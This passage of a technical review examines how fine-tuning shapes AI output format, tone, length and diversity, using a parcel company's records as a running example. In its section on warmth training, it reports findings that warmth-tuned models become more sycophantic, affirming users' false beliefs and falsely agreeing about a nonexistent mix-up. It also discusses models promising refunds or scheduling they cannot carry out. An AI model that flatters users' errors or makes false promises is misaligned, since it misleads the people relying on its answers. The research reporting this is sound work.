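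The comparison also favours reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the researchers couldn't produce enough valid JSON answers for their complex schemas, so the SFT models had weaker training data. Reinforcement learning has a practical advantage here because it needs only a checker, but the comparison gives little evidence of how SFT would perform with good examples. Second, the comments made a large difference. In a shorter experiment with the 3B model, reinforcement learning with a simple pass-or-fail reward raised the SchemaBench score only from 28.5% to 31.2%. Adding the comments raised it to 44.9%, compared with 35.6% for adding partial credit without them. Much of the advantage may come from letting the model reason about the structure as it writes.

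Hu and Wu report a similar ranking on a recipe task. Qwen3-4B produced valid JSON 72.1% of the time after SFT, 92.1% after reinforcement learning and 100% with constrained decoding. They found that validity improved during the first 100 training steps and content improved mostly afterwards. However, their reward gave validity twice the weight of correct content, which could by itself produce this order. The paper also shows signs of carelessness, since it misnames its own training algorithm and lists as missing a comparison that appears in its results.

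Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, used reinforcement learning before SFT, the reverse of the usual order. They work for MasterControl, a company interested in turning old manufacturing records into structured data. They first trained a base model with 1.5 billion weights on 20,000 examples, rewarding it for matching fields, output of the right length and correct tags around its reasoning and answer. They then used SFT on 10,000 worked examples to teach it details such as unusual field names.

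On average, the final model filled in 62.4% of fields correctly, compared with 42.9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.4% for DeepSeek R1, a far larger model. Neither had received the special training. Agarwal and colleagues did not test a version trained with SFT alone, so their experiment doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

For a simple object like record A, these results give the parcel company little reason to start with reinforcement learning. The company can write good examples by hand and use constrained decoding to enforce the format. Reinforcement learning makes more sense when the schemas are complicated and correct examples are hard to produce.

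### Does the training format have to match the task?

CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether models can predict what a short Python function will return, or find an input that produces a given result. In its experiments, fine-tuning helped most when the training examples had the same format as the test questions.

Newer tool-call results from Lu and colleagues also suggest that a familiar format matters a lot. Before SFT, LLaMA-3.1 8B scored 65.1% on the simplest calls in the official tool-calling format, but only 0.4% when asked for the same kind of call as JSON that followed a schema. After SFT on data that included many tool calls converted to this JSON format, it scored 72.1%. The model could evidently choose functions and inputs before SFT, but could rarely write them in the required JSON format.

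In the STAGE experiments, Ahn and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on three other datasets, converted to the same arrangement of report, schema and JSON answer. Despite the matching format, all three made the model worse on the STAGE test. The most damaging was Glaive, a collection of conversations with function calls, which lowered schema validity by 47.9 percentage points and correct values by 34.5. Lu and colleagues had used Glaive as part of the mixture that improved tool calls. It may have taught the wrong task for the STAGE test, which asks for an average of about 95 values from a document, whereas the inputs to a function call are usually short.

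### What counts as good minutes?

Minutes have a looser format than JSON. They typically use bullets or short sections to record what people discussed, what they decided and who will do what next. AutoMin is a competition held every two years for systems that write minutes. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as turning a transcript into a bulleted list of the meeting's main contents, rather than a summary in paragraphs.

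Meeting minutes have no single correct version for a model to copy. In the competition's collection of technical project meetings, some meetings have as many as 11 sets of minutes by different people. Customs also vary between organisations. The human-written minutes in the project test set average 429 words, while those from the European Parliament average 168.

AutoMin scores minutes from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether they cover the main topics, read fluently, use correct grammar and leave out unimportant material. None of these directly measures layout. In 2025, the organisers had no money for human judges, so they used GPT-4 and automatic measures of similarity to human-written minutes. The most common such measure is ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases.

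GPT-4 was a poor judge in the 2023 competition. It gave similar scores on all four criteria, and when it compared two systems, it agreed with human judges less than two-thirds of the time, and often only slightly more than half the time. ROUGE agreed with the human judges more often. For 2025, the organisers told GPT-4 to list the facts in the minutes and find support for each in the transcript before scoring. They hoped this would help, but they had no human scores to check whether it did.

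### Training on several kinds of meeting

A company that wants one model to write minutes for different departments may have thousands of examples from one department and only a few dozen from another. Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, studied this problem with five collections of English meetings. They fine-tuned a compressed version of Mistral-7B-Instruct with LoRA and computed the loss only on the minutes.

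The researchers compared two ways to divide the same amount of training data among the collections. The natural mixture kept each collection's share in proportion to its size, so the two largest supplied about 95% of the tokens. The balanced mixture gave each collection 20%, repeating meetings from the small ones where necessary. The researchers built both mixtures at five sizes, from 2 million to 32 million tokens, and also trained a separate model on each collection.

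The table gives ROUGE scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the largest mixtures.

| Collection | Training meetings | Untrained | Natural mixture | Balanced mixture | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI (academic) | 43 | 0.325 | 0.281 | 0.445 | 0.210 |
| ELITR (technical projects) | 84 | 0.389 | 0.204 | 0.367 | 0.126 |
| AMI (product design) | 98 | 0.435 | about 0.39 | about 0.49 | 0.382 |
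| EuroParlMin (European Parliament) | 2,065 | 0.330 | 0.534 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| MeetingBank (city councils) | 5,169 | 0.220 | 0.694 | 0.648 | 0.703 |

Balancing improved results on all three small collections but somewhat lowered quality on MeetingBank. The difference for EuroParlMin was too small to distinguish from chance variation between training runs. A second model, Llama-3.2-3B, showed the same overall pattern. On the small collections, training on the natural mixture gave worse results than no fine-tuning, probably because the model learned to write all minutes in the style of the parliament and the councils. On ELITR, the model trained on the balanced mixture did not beat the model without fine-tuning by this measure, although it scored slightly higher on a measure of similarity in meaning.

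More data did not solve the problem for the natural mixture. Even at 32 million tokens, the natural mixture contained only 436,000 tokens from ICSI, barely more than the 397,000 in the balanced mixture of 2 million tokens.

#### Equal tokens or equal examples

Sood and colleagues also tried a mixture with 43 meetings from each collection. ICSI's transcripts are longer, so they supplied 578,000 tokens, compared with 137,000 from MeetingBank. Compared with a balanced mixture of similar size, the ROUGE score rose from 0.258 to 0.292 on ICSI and fell from 0.562 to 0.505 on MeetingBank. The MeetingBank result is more reliable because ICSI has only six test meetings.

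The researchers recommend balancing by tokens for this reason, but their counts include the transcripts, which the loss ignores. ICSI examples average about 13,400 tokens, while the minutes in the ICSI test set average only 628. Two collections with equal numbers of tokens can therefore have quite different shares of the loss. The parcel company should count the tokens in its responses as well as in its full records.

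#### The right form with the wrong content

The separate models for the three small collections are the clearest example of a model learning form before content. The ICSI model reproduced the section headings of the reference minutes but wrote nearly the same text under each. The AMI model repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit on 7 of its 20 test meetings. These models received only 15 to 35 updates and were still improving when training ended, so longer training might have helped. The model trained on the balanced mixture received many more updates on these collections and could also draw on what it learned from the other collections.

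ROUGE also partly measures form. GPT-4o scored poorly in the initial comparison, before any fine-tuning, because it added headings, attendance lists and closing formalities that the reference minutes lacked. Its city council minutes covered the reference content well but averaged 575 tokens, compared with 101 in the references. Some of Mistral's large improvement on MeetingBank therefore probably comes from learning the councils' brief style.

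Sood and colleagues also had another language model check individual facts, to look beyond wording. On average across the five collections, minutes from the largest balanced mixture contained 37% of the facts in the reference minutes, compared with 33% for the natural mixture. Human reviewers found that the checker was too lenient, so the true figures are probably lower.

The checker also looked for facts that the transcript did not support, and these were most common in the European Parliament minutes. About a quarter of the training transcripts from that collection were cut short because they were too long for the model, but their minutes still covered the whole session. So the model was learning to report decisions from parts of the meeting that were missing from its input. Sood and colleagues did not test whether this caused the errors, but training on outputs that contain information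 missing from the input is a risk for any format. If the parcel company's staff filled in record A partly from a phone call with Dana, the model would learn to supply details that her email doesn't contain.

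## How do examples set tone, length and layout?

The reply in record B, to a complaint about a broken mug, is two apologetic sentences of plain prose. A model trained on many such records learns their tone, length and layout together, because all three come from the same tokens.

### Can 100 examples teach a tone?

Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, trained models to sound natural in spoken conversations with customers. Both work for Restack, which has a commercial interest in the result because it offers software for running custom models, and they end the paper by recommending it.

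The training data started as Wikipedia passages. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a question and answer about each passage, then rephrased the answer in a conversational tone. One rephrased answer, about a closed swimming pool, begins with "Well" and calls the owner's widow his wife. The researchers kept only answers that scored at least 75 on the Flesch reading-ease formula:

$$\text{Flesch} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

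They collected 10,000 pairs this way and set 1,000 aside for testing. They counted a test answer as conversational if it scored 60 or more. Record B has 20 words, 2 sentences and 33 syllables, which gives a score of 57, so it would fail. Changing "We apologise" to "We're sorry" would raise the score to 66. The formula gives higher scores for short words and short sentences, which are easier to follow by ear, but it can't detect an apology or a false statement.

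The untuned models received a long system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. It included an explanation of the Flesch score and instructions to answer conversationally, in one to four sentences, with a score above 60. The tuned models received a shorter prompt with only an instruction to use a natural, conversational tone. The table shows the share of test answers that counted as conversational.

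| Model | Long prompt, no training | 100 examples | 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4% | 90.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6% | 90.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, across 18 settings | 23.1% | 23.2% to 95.1% | 46.1% to 97.9% |

One hundred examples were enough for both OpenAI models, but for Llama the result depended heavily on the training settings. Marquardt and Brule write that most configurations passed 90% with 100 examples, but in their detailed results only 3 of the 18 Llama settings did. All three used the highest learning rate and stored the model's frozen weights in a compressed form. Five passes over 100 examples amount to only about 16 updates, so a low learning rate may not have changed the model enough.

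The comparison with prompting is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The long prompt contained no sample answers, which often help a model more than a description of the desired style. The researchers had filtered the training data with the formula they used for scoring, so the tuned models were trained on thousands of examples that scored well.

To check that the content had survived, Marquardt and Brule used a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They compared the embedding $a$ of the model's answer with the embedding $b$ of the expected answer:

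$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. With 9,000 examples, average similarity rose from 0.85 to 0.87 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.79 to about 0.85 for the best Llama versions. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning did not damage the content. But the expected answers were conversational too, so a change in style alone could have raised the score.

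### What did training for warmth change?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested accuracy directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had donated, which contained 3,667 model answers. The sample had equal shares of factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and other requests. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every answer to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts, and checked 50 of the rewrites.

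The rewriting instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). GPT-4o was to write like the user's closest friend, with empathy, reassurance, an informal style and the word "we", and to validate the user's feelings. It was not to add bullet points or make the answer much longer.

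The researchers used SFT to train five instruction-tuned models on these answers: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. To measure a text's warmth, they used an older language model to calculate how much more likely the text was to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the tuned models warmer. Most of the increase in warmth came in the first two passes through the data, so the researchers tested the models after the second pass.

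On factual questions, every model made more mistakes after the training.

| Test | What it covers | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 4.9 |

Training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between models and tests. Error rates before training ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models or conditions.

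Personal remarks could make the difference larger. When a user's message also expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than that of the original models. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the message expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

The researchers also tested sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. They added a false belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This raised the error rates of both versions of each model, but the warm versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the question also included an emotional remark, the gap was 12.1 points.

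#### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

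For the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style that was direct, brief and unemotional. Depending on the model and the test condition, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold versions made fewer errors than the warm versions throughout, although the difference was statistically significant in only 79% of conditions. This makes it unlikely that the conversations or the training process caused the loss of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may still differ in more than warmth.

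A system prompt telling the original models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, so the problem is not unique to fine-tuning.

The experiment does not show exactly what the models learned. They may have extended the habit of validating feelings to validating beliefs. The researchers suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and that fine-tuning may strengthen a link the model already learned from human text. Real users may combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question less often than these tests did, so the results don't measure how many extra errors a deployed chatbot would make.

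A model can copy a manner that doesn't fit the question, as one of the sample answers shows. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for an earlier mix-up and told the user they were right, though the question as printed mentions no mix-up. The model then wrongly named John Swinney, who succeeded Alex Salmond, the leader who resigned.

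### How can both results be true?

Similarity of meaning does not measure accuracy. Suppose the parcel company accepts damage claims for 30 days, and an upset customer writes that she thinks she has 60. Two answers might both sympathise, but one corrects her and the other confirms the 60 days. They could share almost every other word, so their embeddings would be very similar. In the tone study, a wrong year in the answer about the swimming pool would also have changed the score little.

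Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Say Less, Mean Better*, developed a way to shorten answers, but their first version often cut them off mid-sentence. They warn that comparing texts for similarity can miss this kind of error too, so they counted incomplete answers instead.

The two tone studies also trained models for different styles. A conversational answer needs simple sentences, while a warm one, as Ibrahim and colleagues defined it, also comforts the user. The results for the cold models show that a change of style need not reduce accuracy, so Restack's models may have stayed as accurate as before. But Marquardt and Brule did not check the models' answers for factual errors or test the models with users who were sad or mistaken. These results give the parcel company enough reason to test factual accuracy separately from tone.

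### When a polite phrase makes a promise

Some polite phrases also imply that the speaker can do something. OpenAI warns, for example, about the offer "I will schedule this meeting for you" from a model that can't schedule anything.

A human assistant with access to a calendar could have written that sentence truthfully. The model learns to produce the same words after similar requests, but SFT does not connect it to a calendar. The sentence is friendly, grammatical and relevant, so a check of tone would find nothing wrong with it.

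The refund promise in record B carries the same risk, because the model may promise a refund that nobody issues. Rewriting answers to sound warmer could add more of these promises, since a natural way to reassure someone is to say "we'll get this sorted for you".

The company can remove refund promises from its training examples, or connect the model to the payment system and train it to mention a refund only after the system confirms one. Telling the model in the prompt not to promise refunds may help, but that instruction would conflict with every example that promises a refund.

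### How does a model learn when to stop?

A model ends its answer by producing an end-of-response token, which usually counts towards the loss. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) describes a training run of this kind on more than half a million examples.

A simple model shows how this token controls length. Suppose an answer stops after each sentence with probability $q$, however many sentences came before. Every answer has at least one sentence. With probability $1-q$ it continues, and from there the expected number of further sentences is the same as at the start. The expected length $E$ is therefore

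$$E = 1 + (1-q)E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{1}{q}$$

If $q$ is 0.5, answers average two sentences. If it is 0.1, they average ten.

The training data determine $q$. If 100 complaint answers contain 200 sentences, the end token follows 100 of the 200, so $q$ is 0.5. Each sentence before the last also trains the model not to stop there, because raising the probability of the next word lowers that of the end token. If the company adds 100 answers of ten sentences each from another department, the end token follows 200 of 1,200 sentences, so $q$ falls to one in six and the average length rises to six sentences.

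With a constant $q$ of 0.5, half of all answers would stop after one sentence, and one in eight would run past three. A real model can do better because its chance of stopping can depend on the prompt and everything it has written so far. To match record B every time, the model has to make stopping very unlikely after the first sentence and very likely after the second. It can also learn to stop at different points for complaints and other requests, if it can distinguish them.

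Training examples that are cut off can teach a model the wrong way to end a response. OpenAI removes tokens from the end of any example that exceeds its length limit, which is 65,536 tokens for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. No complaint would be that long, but a transcript or report could be.

#### Is stopping earlier enough?

Alyosify and colleagues raised the end token's score as an answer grew longer, until the model stopped. This required no training. They tested it on three models with 330 questions.

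| Method | Reduction in tokens | Answers cut off | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 5.7% | 8.42 |
| Higher end-token score only | 32.6% | 59.3% | 7.51 |
| Instruction to be brief only | 45.3% | 0.6% | 8.07 |
| Full method | 47.6% | 0.0% | 8.04 |

Raising the score alone cut most answers off in the middle of a sentence or a structure such as a list. The full method raised the score only at suitable stopping points, such as the end of a sentence, and also asked the model for a complete answer of about 200 words. Most of the reduction in tokens came from that instruction, although its effect ranged from 17.5% fewer tokens for Mistral-7B to 68.4% fewer for Qwen2.5-3B.

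To write a good short answer, a model therefore has to leave out less important material from the beginning, not just stop early. Short training examples can teach it which details to include as well as when to stop, but they can also teach it to leave out too much. Even with the full method, the language model that judged the answers marked 22.9% of them as missing requested information, compared with 12.6% of the originals, though it tended to report too many omissions.

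### Do longer examples make better answers?

Two 2024 studies found that training on the longest answers in a dataset worked surprisingly well. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in the Alpaca instruction dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model won 46.3% of comparisons against a model trained on the hand-picked LIMA examples, lost 28.3% and tied the rest. In a small human evaluation, it won 71.0% of 425 comparisons against the model trained on all of Alpaca.

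The table shows results from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training data for Llama-2-7B | Average answer length (full Alpaca = 1) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 1.0 | 2.74% |
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 2.3 | 2.74% |
| 1,000 longest from Alpaca | 3.1 | 3.16% |
| The same 1,000, rewritten | 3.0 | 6.00% |

For the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo criticised and rewrote the selected answers to improve their style, structure and level of detail. This nearly doubled the win rate while slightly shortening the model's answers, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

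Zhao and colleagues also forced two weaker models to write longer answers by blocking the end token for the first 150 tokens. These models' answers became about as long as those of the model trained on the longest examples, but GPT-4 and a second judge, Google's PaLM-2, still preferred that model's answers.

The researchers then followed one model during training. Although the training examples were long, the model's answers grew steadily shorter after an early stage, while its win rate kept rising. The answers may have shortened because the model learned to recognise when an answer was complete, but the researchers did not test this. Early in training, it might have rambled or repeated itself because the end token was still unlikely.

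Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion with three datasets. A model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples beat one trained on the full dataset in 68% of comparisons and lost in 20%. For one of the other datasets, 1,000 examples were too few and he needed 4,200. On all three datasets, models trained on the shortest answers lost more often than they won, by at least 79 percentage points.

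These studies used GPT-4 as the main judge, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers. Shen examined 50 of the winning answers and found four that GPT-4 had preferred for their detail even though they were worse. Detail was also more useful in answering the test questions than it would be in answering a damaged-parcel complaint. The parcel company should choose examples of the length its customers need, rather than the longest ones its staff have written.

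*Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of models from the French company Mistral, gives more recent evidence that long examples have disadvantages. The more long step-by-step reasoning Mistral added to a chat model's SFT data, the better the model did on science and mathematics benchmarks. But the model also began to reflect at length, talk to itself and backtrack in its answers, which Mistral considered unnatural in a general chat assistant.

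### Headings, lists and markdown

Models also produce layout by writing tokens. Most chat models use markdown, in which a hash sign makes a heading, a hyphen makes a bullet and double asterisks make bold text. If the company's email system doesn't convert these symbols into formatting, customers will see the raw symbols.

Models first learn markdown in pretraining. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) notes that much high-quality web text comes from sites that use it, such as the code-sharing site GitHub and the question site Stack Exchange. Developers who select training text for quality therefore also select for markdown, though nobody has published a precise estimate of how much of the training text uses it.

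Base models answer mostly in plain text, according to *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025). Chat models format their answers more distinctively. ChatGPT often used headings and bolded the main point of each numbered item, while Claude tended to use simpler lists, often with no bold text or headings. A classifier that saw only the markdown elements could identify which chat model had written an answer 73.1% of the time, compared with 38.5% for base models.

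A small change in the probability of one hyphen can change the layout of a whole answer, as with the opening brace in record A, because the first bullet makes a second much more likely. If half of the company's complaint answers use bullets for no clear reason, the model can learn only that bullets appear about half the time.

Layout is hard to measure because the best layout depends on the question. *MDEval* (2025) uses a strong model such as GPT-4o to rewrite an answer in markdown without changing its content. A program then extracts the structural elements from both versions and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. The result is a score from 0 to 1, where higher means better structure. Markdown structure suits a long set of instructions, but a heading would be out of place above the two-sentence apology in record B.

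Models also make mistakes within a layout. *FMBench* (2026) reports broken nested lists, malformed tables, inconsistent heading levels and unclosed code blocks. It combines SFT with reinforcement learning to improve both structure and meaning, and finds a trade-off between the two.

### Why do tuned answers sound alike?

Ren and Sutherland's models gradually became less likely to rephrase a training answer, and the texts that fine-tuned models generate show a similar loss of variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this loss in six models they fine-tuned on Alpaca. They generated several answers to each prompt and used Self-BLEU to measure how many words and phrases the answers shared. Self-BLEU runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means less variety.

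| Model | Stories, before SFT | Stories, after SFT | Short instructions, before SFT | Short instructions, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Overlap rose in every case except Qwen's stories. Qwen had already been post-trained and reasoned step by step even when writing a story, which may explain why its answers overlapped so much before SFT.

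Quality also rose in every case, according to a language model that scored coherence, consistency and fluency, so some of the lost variety was probably poor or irrelevant text. Self-BLEU measures shared wording rather than shared ideas, so it can overstate how similar two different stories are when their phrasing is similar.

Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes: the model concentrates on the most common patterns in the training data at the expense of rare ones, and it loses some of the variety it learned in pretraining. They tested changes to the loss function that address each cause.

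Focal loss gives more weight to tokens the model finds difficult. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. Under the ordinary loss, a token with a probability of 0.1 contributes 22 times as much as one with a probability of 0.9. With $\gamma = 2$, it contributes about 1,770 times as much, so the model has little reason to keep practising phrases it already knows.

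The other change, called GEM, makes training push less probability onto a single token. It calculates the gradient from an exaggerated version of the model's probabilities. For instance, if the correct token has a probability of 0.8 and an alternative has 0.2, GEM might treat them as 0.94 and 0.06. The upward push on the correct token then falls from 0.2 to 0.06, which leaves more probability for alternatives.

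The researchers combined both ideas in a loss called TOFU. On the short instructions, it reduced overlap from 36–47 to 16–24, depending on the model, while quality fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. These results come from the method's inventors. Judging from the table, most models still had less variety than before SFT.

A company that uses a commercial training service usually can't change the loss, but it can change the number of passes through the data. OpenAI recommends one or two fewer passes if answers become less varied than expected, and one or two more if the model doesn't follow the examples closely enough. Extra passes are more often needed for tasks with a single correct answer, such as extracting data. The parcel company may therefore want more passes for record A than for record B. If it trains one model on both, it can repeat the JSON records within the dataset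 and write several different apologies for the complaints.

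## When does a learned format appear where nobody asked for it?

Suppose the parcel company trains a model only on record A, in which every answer is a JSON object. Someone then asks it for a short birthday poem, and it replies:

`{"order_id": null, "issue": "birthday poem", "urgency": "low"}`

This invented reply is an example of format specialization, in which a fine-tuned model uses the output format it was trained on for tasks that call for another. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) count as format anything the training outputs have in common, including their language, length, punctuation and capitalisation.

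Format specialization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on, but the parcel model may log new emails perfectly and still answer a poem request with JSON. The JSON reply doesn't show that the model has lost knowledge, either. A specialized model may still write a good poem if the software supplies the first line, whereas a model that has forgotten how to write verse will fail however its answer begins.

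### Why the records allow both rules

"Always write JSON" and "write JSON when asked to log an email" predict exactly the same tokens for every copy of record A, so the loss can't favour either. A toy model shows what training does in this situation. Suppose the model only chooses between opening with a brace and opening with a word, and the probability $p$ of the brace follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + b + w s$$

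Here $c$ is the starting preference for the prompt, and $s$ is 1 if the prompt asks the model to log an email and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts $b$, a general preference for JSON, and $w$, a preference tied to the request, both of which start at zero. The gradient of the loss is $p - y$ for $b$ and $(p - y)s$ for $w$, where $y$ is 1 if the training example opens with a brace and 0 otherwise. Since $s$ is 1 in every training example, the two gradients are identical, and half of the change goes into $b$.

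Suppose the brace starts with a probability of 0.05 for emails and 0.01 for poems. When training has raised the probability for emails to 0.99, it is 0.30 for poems. If training continues until the probability for emails is 0.999, it rises to 0.58 for poems, even though no training record mentions a poem.

Adding poem requests with answers in verse lowers $b$ and leaves $w$ unchanged, because $s$ and $y$ are both 0 for those examples. Training on the emails then raises $w$ to compensate, and the model learns to write JSON when asked. A real model has billions of weights and may not split the change evenly, but it needs the same kind of counterexample.

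### The true-or-false experiment

Wang and colleagues showed the problem in mT5 XXL, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 2,490 sentence pairs from the RTE dataset. The model had to answer "True" if the second sentence followed from the first, and "False" if it didn't.

During training, the model also answered trivia questions, each preceded by a sample question and answer to show the expected form. After 300 training steps (about eight passes over the data, at 64 examples per step), 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its answers to requests to translate English into German were also "True" or "False".

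To find out when the model learned the format, the researchers made a second version of the dataset with shuffled labels. This version could teach the model to answer "True" or "False" but not which answer was right. At the start of training, the gradients from the real and shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity close to 1), but by step 400 the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. The first updates therefore mostly taught the format. Similarly, old output habits disappeared early in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

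Another of their results helps rule out lost knowledge as the main cause. After they fine-tuned the same model on multiple-choice questions with the answers A, B, C and D, its score on a true-or-false test about word meanings fell from 49.7% to zero. A model that had forgotten everything about words could still score about 50% by guessing, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving either accepted answer.

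### Training the format separately

Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy that stores most of the format outside the model:

1. They froze the model and trained a soft prompt, a set of 100 vectors placed before the input. The vectors take the place of words but needn't match any real ones. This stage lasted up to 5,000 steps.
2. They froze the soft prompt, left it attached and trained the model's own weights on the same examples for up to 1,000 steps.
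3. When they used the model, they kept the soft prompt for tasks with the trained format and removed it for all others.

By the second stage, the soft prompt already makes "True" and "False" likely, so the format contributes little to the gradient. Most of the remaining loss comes from choosing between the two answers, and the model's weights change mainly to improve that choice.

The table compares this method with standard fine-tuning on RTE. For every test except RTE itself, the prompt included one sample answer.

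| Test | Before training | Standard fine-tuning | Two-stage fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, the trained task | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CB, a similar task answered true, false or neither | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| XSum, one-sentence news summaries | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The first three rows give percentages of correct answers, and the last gives a ROUGE score out of 100. Two-stage fine-tuning matched the standard method on the trained task and preserved the model's ability to answer trivia questions. It did worse on CB, where the trained format helped.

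One test article reported that Lewis Hamilton had won the Italian Grand Prix. The original model's summary named the British Grand Prix, and the model with standard fine-tuning answered "True". After two-stage training, the model named the right race.

The order of the stages matters. When the researchers trained the soft prompt and the model together, the TriviaQA score fell to 0.75%.

The method worked less well when the trained task was translation from English to French. Standard fine-tuning left the model prone to answering in French when asked for German. Two-stage training raised its German translation score from 4.0 to 15.5, well above the original model's, but its XSum score fell from 6.4 to 1.5. The soft prompt evidently had not absorbed everything specific to translation.

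All these models had fewer than 15 billion weights. The parcel company would also need software that accepts vectors as input, which text-only services do not. It would also have to decide for each request whether to attach the soft prompt.

### Does it still happen in newer models?

Models released since 2022 still carry trained formats into other tasks. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Training on classification, where the answer is a short label, lowered scores by an average of 61.4% on tasks that required longer answers. Training on tasks with longer answers changed classification scores by 0.3%, which was not statistically significant.

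That contrast partly reflects how they scored the models. For classification, they compared the probabilities of the permitted labels and ignored what the model would have written, so a model that had started to answer every question with a paragraph could still score well. The untrained models also performed close to chance on classification, so training could not have lowered their scores much.

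Sun and Dredze also varied the prompt layout. After fine-tuning, Llama3-8B did about as well with a readable instruction as with the exact layout used in fine-tuning, and worst with the bare input. Versions of OLMo from early in pretraining depended much more on the fine-tuning layout.

#### Learning the format and then losing something else

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) used a card game to separate format from reasoning. The model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

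Llama-3.2-11B's format errors stopped falling by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the changed rules peaked at around checkpoint 140 and then declined, because the model was becoming tied to the rules of the trained game. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the decline, since results on new hands under the original rules kept improving. Format specialization does not explain it either, since both versions of the game required the same form of answer.

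Reinforcement learning restored some of the lost accuracy, but only when it started from a middle range of checkpoints, and it rarely beat the best earlier SFT checkpoint. A broader experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning may help less with following instructions about form. They used SFT to train Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics. One of their tests, IFEval, checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a length limit or a required layout.

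| Qwen-2.5-7B | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tests outside the training subject | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |

The average score recovered most of its loss, while the IFEval score barely changed. A smaller Qwen model showed a similar pattern on IFEval. The researchers picked the best checkpoint using these tests, which probably exaggerates the fall during SFT but doesn't explain why the IFEval score failed to recover. The reinforcement learning rewarded mathematics, so it provided little training in following layout instructions.

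#### Formats attached to accidental cues

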